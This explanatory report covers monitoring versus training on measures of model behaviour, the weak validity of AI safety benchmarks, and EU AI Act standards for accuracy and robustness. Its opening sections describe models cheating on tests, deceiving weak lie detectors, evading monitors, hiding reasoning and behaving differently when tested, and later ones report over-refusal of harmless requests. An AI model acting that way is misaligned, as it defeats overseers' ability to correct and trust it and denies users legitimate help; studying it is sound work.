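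A drawback of the policy is that the developer knowingly lets training reinforce flagged behaviour that earned a high reward. OpenAI is also expanding the graders that score its models' work so that they judge how a model completed a task. A grader that lowers the reward for misbehaviour it detects imposes the kind of penalty that Hochberg analyses. The company is in effect training on one set of measures and keeping another for observation, which works only if a model that learns to get past the graders doesn't also get past the monitors.

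There is good evidence that training on measures of behaviour can work. One team whose experiment Hochberg reviews penalised easily detected cheating during training, which stopped both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour that accompanied it. Another team penalised models for responses that a lie detector flagged. The models answered honestly when the detector was more accurate, but deceived in over 85% of responses when it was less accurate. The benefits of training on good conduct may also spread. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models...* (2026) reports that a model which OpenAI trained on realistic scenarios behaved better in other areas too. A developer who kept every measure of honesty out of training would lose these benefits.

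Hochberg's own analysis of 266 published training runs gives some support to each side. In these runs, a model earned reward for passing a visible coding test and lost reward when a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, rated it as deceptive. Additional tests showed whether its code really worked. The share of runs in which the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all the tests by more than 30 percentage points fell from 72% with no penalty for a deceptive rating to 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty increased. The penalty therefore seems to have helped, but a low score from the probe was poor evidence that a particular model was sound. Of the 119 runs with low scores, 75 had a gap of more than 10 points between the two pass rates, as did 33 of the 67 that also passed a second check with the same probe.

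The probe's scores may have been somewhat useful for training but a weak test of the resulting models. A developer who wants to use a measure for both purposes needs a second monitor that relies on different evidence and that she never trains on. In the earlier example, if this monitor catches 80% of concealed cheating, it will flag 800 of the 1,000 unsolvable tasks when the training monitor flags 300. If cheating had stopped, neither would flag any. Agreement between the monitors is less informative than disagreement, because a model may have learned to evade both or may recognise that it is being tested.

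Keeping a measure out of training also takes care. Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally trained on this reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* agrees with OpenAI's conclusions about its own case, but estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training led the models to leave concerning things, such as goals of gaining power, out of their reasoning. That could also affect later models that learn from these models' outputs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic's procedures, but notes that the company's safety case did not rely much on monitoring this reasoning.

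A measure can influence a model even if it never enters the reward. Suppose a developer trains a version, runs an independent monitor on it, and trains another from scratch whenever the monitor flags one. If 90% of versions cheat in a concealed way and the monitor misses one in five of those, then of every 100 versions, 10 honest ones and 18 cheating ones pass, so the version she releases has a 64% chance of being one that cheats. If she responds to the first failure by fixing the tasks that rewarded cheating, so that only 10% of new versions cheat, the chance falls to about 2% with the same monitor and miss rate.

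## Whether safety benchmark scores track safety

When a company releases a language model, it usually reports the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which buyers and auditors compare with other models' scores. These scores reliably distinguish a model that helps with almost anything from one that refuses most dangerous requests. They are less reliable for judging which of two ordinary models is safer, and less reliable still for predicting how often a model will misbehave in use.

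### Prompts, answers and a scorer

A safety benchmark starts with a set of prompts, typically harmful requests such as asking for a phishing email. The model answers each one, and a scorer turns the answers into a result. The scorer usually consists of a second language model, called the judge, a rubric, and a threshold above which an answer counts as unsafe. The result is often a simple share:

unsafe rate = answers marked unsafe ÷ all answers

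Choosing a scorer involves choosing a definition of harm, and definitions differ. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five well-known benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies.

| Benchmark | Judge model | What counts against an answer |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | It raises an ethical concern |
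| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | It complies with a request that breaks policy (at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5) |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | It contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It gives some kind of answer |

Suppose someone asks how criminals use data breaches to find people's addresses, and a chatbot explains in general terms that they combine leaked records. This answer would probably count as safe under the JailbreakBench rubric and unsafe under the ForbiddenQuestions one.

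Researchers have no direct measure of a model's safety to check benchmark scores against, so they look for convergent and discriminant validity. Benchmarks for the same harm should rank models in a similar order, and should agree with each other more than benchmarks for different harms do. Scores should also predict how models behave in ordinary use.

### Swapping the scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each of the five prompt sets with each of the five scorers, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three "abliterated" models, modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and six popular fine-tuned models, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers, so any difference between scorers on one prompt set comes from the scoring.

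The differences were large. These are the approximate unsafe rates for the answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts:

| Scorer | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (its own) | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

A developer who could choose the scorer could report almost any result here for the same answers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also marked nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets, so the researchers left it out when they ranked the models.

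Khan and Hadfield-Menell held the prompts fixed and changed the scorer, then held the scorer fixed and changed the prompts. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts did. Changing the scorer made the bigger difference for eight of the 13 models. They call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small. They also replaced each scorer as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge, the rubric or the threshold matters most.

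The unsafe rate varied by 0.056 across prompt sets with the JailbreakBench scorer and by 0.142 with StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the smaller variation to JailbreakBench's strict requirement for specific harmful details. But a strict scorer with low unsafe rates has less room to vary, and a scorer that never marked anything unsafe would not vary at all.

How much scorers disagreed also depended on the prompts. They disagreed most about answers to prompts from HarmEval, which filtered its prompts with a toxicity classifier. The classifier selected for offensive wording rather than for requests where a harmful answer is easy to recognise.

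The top and bottom of the ranking hardly depended on the combination. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The middle was much less stable. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places, and a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. A bank or hospital using the benchmarks to compare specialised models would therefore be relying on the least dependable part of the ranking.

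### Fraud and privacy

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. For each category of harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the two rank correlations shown in the table. The first compares different benchmarks' rankings of the models on that harm. The second compares a single benchmark's rankings of the models on that harm and on others. If the benchmarks measure distinct harms, the first correlation should be higher.

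| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories passed this test, all by 0.03 or less, and three more failed by less than 0.03. With 13 models, differences this small mean little. The gap between 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy is much more informative. If one model scores higher than another on two fraud benchmarks, the difference is probably real, whereas two privacy benchmarks may well rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

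Fraud is easier to judge than privacy because the harmful product, such as a scam email, is usually recognisable. Many privacy prompts are less clear, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information or how someone might react to a company that secretly collected their travel history. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and the "privacy" category may cover quite different prompts in two benchmarks.

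Even the high correlations show only that the benchmarks detect a general willingness to help with harmful requests, not that they can rank two models that both usually refuse. A model that helps with fraud usually helps with malware too, and including three models with their refusals removed in the pool tends to produce agreement on any harm that models normally refuse.

### One score for several behaviours

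HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, averages several benchmarks into one safety score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether the leaderboard's tests of harmful requests measure a single tendency to refuse. On three of the four relevant datasets, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, so the results barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

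They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the prompt separates weak models from strong ones:

probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

If refusal is one ability, a single ability score (θ) per model should predict the results about as well as several. The researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the results from 81 models on 398 prompts and predicted the rest. The best version with one ability assigned the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%.

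Copyright stands out because whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them, while refusing to help make a weapon depends on how its developer trained it to respond. When the researchers removed the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (76% against 75%). A single score is therefore a better approximation for dangerous requests alone than for the whole benchmark.

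Because of this mixture, two models with the same score can comply with very different numbers of non-copyright requests. Suppose two models each pass 279 of the 398 prompts, or 70%. Model A passes all 100 copyright prompts and 179 of the others, so it complies with 119 non-copyright requests. Model B passes 20 copyright prompts and 259 of the others, so it complies with 39.

A single score can also create apparent differences between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability differed on 13 prompts. When the researchers matched models separately on the three abilities, only one prompt still showed a difference. This fits the explanation that the single score mixes several behaviours, though matching on the narrower scores may also have hidden some real differences between the companies. The audit covers HELM's way of scoring HarmBench, which uses two language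 models as judges, and results could differ with the benchmark's original classifier.

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found a more extreme case on another leaderboard, aiXamine. They generated new harmful prompts and compared models' rankings on them with the leaderboard's safety rankings. For the overall safety score, Kendall's τ (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was −0.02, which means there was almost no agreement between the rankings.

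The leaderboard averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether its output contains harmful language. When only the seven refusal tests were averaged, τ rose to 0.67, so about five pairs in six were in the same order. The refusal tests provided useful information about refusal, but averaging them with the two harmful-language tests obscured it.

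### Safety scores as capability scores

Some safety scores rise just because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. A developer could therefore present gains in general capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, have since tested this more broadly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and dropped eight that were saturated or gave unreliable results. Capability benchmarks for the same concept, such as reasoning, consistently ranked the models similarly. For bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were often close to zero or negative.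 Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to each other.

One example is BBQ, which is often the only social bias test that companies report for a new commercial model. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model that picks John may hold a stereotype about men, or it may just be bad at reading. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks.

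A model that understands text better makes fewer mistakes of this kind, so a rise in BBQ accuracy can still be good for users. But the rise is poor evidence that the developer has reduced bias, because the model may still rely on stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the answer.

Greater knowledge can also lower a model's safety score. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models use details such as age, education, race and sex to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and gaps between groups lower their scores. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may predict larger gaps, which could explain why more knowledgeable models tend to score worse on this test.

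A test's format also affects its results. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a judge model, than if they measured the same concept. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were also more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. A bias score therefore partly measures how well a model handles that kind of test.

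Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several unrelated problems, and each may have a benchmark that measures it well. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, which could make unrelated capability tests look alike.

Capability only partly explains safety scores. Scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, were much more closely related to scores on other tests of that problem than to scores on tests of reasoning or knowledge. In SSP-Bench, the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family answered 85.5% of the new harmful prompts safely, against 93.8% for the smallest. The largest model sometimes opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful answer in full. The smallest may have scored higher partly because it couldn't produce some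 of the harmful answers, such as an explanation of how to evade moderators.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues tested models on harmless questions that sound sensitive and found that models that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84.

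| Model | Harmful prompts answered safely or refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 51.7% | 98.7% |

Claude 3.5 scores 2.4 points higher than GPT-5 on a leaderboard that uses only harmful prompts, but it refused almost a third of harmless questions, while GPT-5 refused 7%. The models refused most often on discrimination and on sensitive historical or political topics, so a student of racism, for example, is more likely than most users to have harmless questions refused.

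Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse correlation between scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. The trade-off is not fixed, since GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did well on both of Deniz and colleagues' tests. Several of the other models come from the same families, so the correlation partly reflects a few companies' training choices. The benchmark also over-represents prompts on which models disagree, many of them close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. The trade-off is likely to be milder for everyday requests, most of which are nowhere near that boundary. Because of this selection of prompts, Llama's 51.7% also does not estimate how often it answers harmful requests safely in general.

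Over-refusal scores also depend on the benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks. A company that reports how often its model refuses both harmful and harmless requests gives a fairer picture than one that reports only refusals of harmful requests, but two companies' figures are comparable only if both companies used the same prompts and scorer.

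### From test prompts to ordinary use

Even a sound measure of refusal doesn't show how often users will receive harmful answers. In Yu, Engelmann and colleagues' *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, 79% relied mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail share. Such a share ignores how common each kind of request is. The review proposes a simple adjustment:

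estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hate prompts. In a public collection of real conversations, about 500 requests in a million concerned self-harm and 1,400 concerned hate. If the model refused these requests at its benchmark rates, it would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones in every million requests overall, a sixfold difference even though the refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart.

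The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's prompts. It also leaves out severity, although 11 harmful answers about self-harm could easily matter more than 69 hateful ones. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. About 68% tested single exchanges, so they would miss a user who gets a harmful answer gradually over a long conversation. 81% tested only known risks with predetermined prompts, which can't reveal a new kind of failure.

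OpenAI has tested whether its evaluations predict behaviour in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to forecast whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. The first, the company's usual method, uses "challenging prompts" drawn from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The second replays a random sample of recent conversations, with personal identifiers removed, and has the new model write the next answer.

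When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts had predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The replayed conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. The comparison rests on a limited number of cases because OpenAI had challenging prompts only for disallowed content, such as sexual material. Those prompts also have a different purpose, to find out what a model does under pressure, and Williams and colleagues still consider such tests crucial for rare and severe failures.

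Forecasts made by replaying conversations also have limits. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it happened in 35.2. Rare disasters are even harder to forecast, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

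Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's recent conversations. When the researchers used an older public collection instead, their predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 64% of the time.

Benchmarks can also miss model changes that greatly affect users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of models trained to sound warm. They became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

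### When a model recognises the test

A test score is evidence about ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or real use. For every type of conventional test, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts, and it mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

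This shows what a model can do when asked, but not what it thinks about while it works. Alignment tests look for deception and similar misconduct. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. The rate was 0.018% in real use. When real conversations were replayed, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real-use figure, which is another advantage of using them.

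A hypothetical model shows how much this could matter. Suppose it misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real and 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of tests, its measured rate is:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.1%

If the model mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, its actual rate in use is 9.5%, almost nine times the rate measured in the test. But if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, the test is accurate even when the model recognises it. How far a score can mislead therefore depends on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested.

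Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises three relevant studies. In one, adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on the answers of open models. In another, reasoning about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and in a third it made models less likely to take covert actions. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects differ between models in direction as well as size, and knowledge of how tests work may make a model score as safer even if it never mentions a test. The absence of any mention of testing in a model's written reasoning is therefore limited reassurance, especially since training can teach models to conceal what a monitor looks for.

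Developers have become more cautious about their own results. In 2025, Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, such as opportunities for blackmail, because the model often said it recognised them as tests. The company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

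*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for measuring how readily models recognise existing and future benchmarks as tests. A low detection rate makes a good score more credible. If the rate is high, the score may still be right, but the tester needs other evidence that the model behaves the same way in use, such as monitoring after release.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good results are weaker evidence than its bad ones. If it gives dangerous instructions, it is clearly capable of giving them, and a user may get them too. If it refuses, it may be doing so only because it recognises the test.

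### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful for detecting large differences. If someone has stripped a model of its refusals, almost any sensible combination of prompts and scorer will show it. The refusal tests on aiXamine also predicted rankings on prompts written after the tests were. Such tests take only hours, so a developer can run them after every change to a model. A sudden rise in the unsafe rate is a good reason to stop and investigate, even if the exact rate means little.

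Saturated benchmarks, which every good model passes, can also expose a bad model, though they can't identify the best one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models well.

Closer comparisons depend heavily on how the developer reports the score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the judge model and its version, the rubric, the threshold and how the result changes with other scorers. They also advise using at least two benchmarks for harms such as malware, and rechecking judges as models change, because a judge that classified blunt refusals correctly may misclassify a long answer that refuses in part. A company may also need people to review answers involving privacy or hate, where benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful.

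Some organisations, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot, have no suitable benchmark. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes that such an organisation first show that its own test responds to the behaviour of interest rather than to noise or quirks of the set-up. The agency could test a model alongside a copy with its refusals removed, and check that their scores differ by much more than the scores from two runs of the same model. If the test can't tell the model from the altered copy, the agency has no reason to use it on the models it is considering.

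## How the EU AI Act turns trustworthiness into tests

The EU's AI Act will soon require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union to show that their systems are accurate and robust enough, but it doesn't specify how to measure either property or what score would pass. It leaves those details to technical standards, most of which are still drafts, and to the companies themselves.

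### From the legal requirement to the CE mark

Suppose a company develops software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The Act calls the company the software's provider. The software is high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists other high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and deciding who can get a loan.

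Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article contains no metrics or thresholds. Instead, the article requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

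Article 9 goes a little further by requiring the company to test the X-ray software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before selling it. The company sets these itself, but it must do so in advance and they must suit the software's purpose. It must also explain its choice of metrics in the technical documentation and declare the software's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Harmonised standards should guide these choices. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first requests standards from Europe's recognised standards bodies. For the AI Act, it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Experts from industry, universities and civil society write the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't help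 draft the standards. When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act accurately and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows a cited one gains a presumption of conformity. The authorities must then accept that the system meets the legal requirement unless they can show it doesn't. The European Commission notes in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses other methods can still comply, but must itself show that they meet the requirements.

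The provider then puts the system through a conformity assessment. For the X-ray software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence as part of approving the medical device. A company that sells a credit-scoring model checks its own compliance. For some biometric systems, a provider may assess itself only if it has applied the standards in full. In each case, the provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which shows buyers that the product meets EU rules.

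The presumption makes it more important to choose a good measure. If a standard tested robustness only by adding noise to images, software that passed would be presumed to comply even if it failed on a new type of scanner. An authority that suspected a problem would have to find the evidence. The Act does let authorities order changes to a system that presents a risk even when it complies with every requirement, but they would usually learn of the risk only after hospitals had started to use the software.

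### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts will finish the six most delayed drafts, and that drafts already approved by national members will skip the usual final vote.

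The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late standards as one reason. The rules for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Some requirements may never apply to the X-ray software, because the Commission can now limit those that product law already covers at least as well.

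Luxembourg's standards authority lists the main standards and drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The table combines the July list with later news.

| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, with national members since May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, with national members since May |
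| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The dates for risk management and logging come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN's *prEN 18229-1*. The Commission announced the first Official Journal reference on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

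Luxembourg's list has no general standard for accuracy and robustness. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a notice from Serbia's standards institute, describes a draft of one as part 2 of the trustworthiness framework, with a comment period closing on 6 January 2026. By July, the same number belonged to a draft on transparency. The list includes only major standards, so work on robustness may well continue under another number, but providers had no finished standard for it.

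EN 18286, the only standard that gives a presumption of conformity, covers how a company is run. The maker of the X-ray software can use it to show that the company has proper procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. A careful company is more likely to make good software, but following the standard doesn't show that this software finds tuberculosis. An existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, could not be used for this purpose because the European Commission considers its goals and definitions a poor match for the Act.

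General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

Choosing a robustness test is not a purely technical decision, because it can determine how many missed cases of tuberculosis count as acceptable. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It said that private bodies were writing standards with far-reaching effects and that the Commission had done too little to make the process open and inclusive.

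The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the bodies to be more transparent. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

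Outsiders also have trouble reading the finished standards, because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell them. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers therefore often use other definitions of robustness. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to release harmonised standards on toy safety. It held that such standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Even with access, a patients' group would find it easier to object to a robustness test while the committee is drafting it.

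### What should stay stable, and under which changes

The robustness document that Europe has already adopted, a technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no test could establish. Tamponi and colleagues make the idea testable by dividing it into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

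Suppose the company measures the X-ray software's detection rate, the share of tuberculosis cases that the software flags. A program that flagged everybody would detect every case, so the company sets the software to wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients. It then tests the software in three conditions against a pass mark of 0.87.

| Test images | Detection rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
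| Original hospital, unaltered | 0.92 | Pass |
| Original hospital, with added noise | 0.90 | Pass |
| New hospital with different scanners | 0.81 | Fail |

If the company runs only the noise test, it can truthfully report that the software passed a robustness test. A hospital that relied on this report but used different scanners would miss 19 of every 100 cases, instead of the 8 it expected.

Whether a system counts as robust also depends on which aspect of performance is measured. AUC, the ranking measure from the credit examples, depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the software gives two patients with tuberculosis scores of 0.9 and 0.6, gives two healthy patients 0.4 and 0.3, and flags anyone above 0.5. It finds both cases. A new scanner produces darker images, which lowers every score by 0.2. The patients with tuberculosis now score 0.7 and 0.4, and the healthy ones 0.2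 and 0.1. The AUC is still a perfect 1, but the software misses one of the two cases. It is therefore entirely robust to the new scanner when measured by AUC, but not when measured by the share of cases it finds, which has halved.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers that used the same broad type of neural network. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested the network against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and testing it on American ones. Both measured how AUC differed between the original and new test conditions. The kidney study didn't set out to measure the effect of a change of population, and the tuberculosis study didn't test attacks. The kidney study also reported how often the attacks caused misclassifications,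 but the tuberculosis study relied on AUC alone, so it would miss a uniform shift in scores like the one in the example.

Neither study chose the wrong test, because the changes that matter depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The right measure depends on these factors too. A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks some good ones, while a shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept more false alarms.

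This makes a general standard hard to write. The Commission has asked for concrete, verifiable specifications. Where no single method fits every use, it wants at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's research centre wants a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. They consider this hardly feasible and expect general standards alone to leave providers free to choose any test they like.

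They propose adding standards for particular fields, each with a catalogue of likely disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce them. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could add new methods and their own experience to it. A catalogue for chest X-rays would almost certainly include a change of scanner, so the company in the example could not easily overlook it.

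But the committees have yet to finish the general documents, and they would have to produce many more. The repository could move faster, because providers' contributions would only be advisory until an official update. It would need careful editing, since providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own systems pass.

### Random samples from a defined use

A catalogue of disturbances doesn't show how many cases to test or what result is good enough. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that an assessment should centre on these numbers. They criticised a draft of the AI Act for demanding a great deal of documentation without any testable level of quality. They call for:

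- a precise definition of where and how people will use the system;
- minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks;
- a test on cases drawn independently and at random from the defined use.

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible X-ray, so the definition is a procedure for collecting one case at a time. For the tuberculosis software, it might start by picking a public hospital in the EU at random, then a day, then an adult whom a doctor has referred for a persistent cough. It would also specify which scanners are permitted and how patients must stand. Independent experts should be able to read the definition and agree on which cases belong.

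The risk analysis then sets the minimum. Nessler and colleagues treat the probability of a failure as a target that the developer has to choose, whereas in ordinary engineering it is often a known property of a component. If doctors and health authorities decide that the software may miss at most 13 cases in 100, the minimum detection rate is 0.87.

If the software detects 90% of the tuberculosis cases in the sample, the company needs about 270 cases to be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 87%. With only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. If one in 100 people in the defined use has the disease, a simple random sample would need about 27,000 people to include 270 cases. Nessler and colleagues accept that such effort is often unavoidable, but they allow testers to sample more heavily from critical groups if the testers can justify it mathematically.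 The company could sample separately from patients with tuberculosis and from healthy people.

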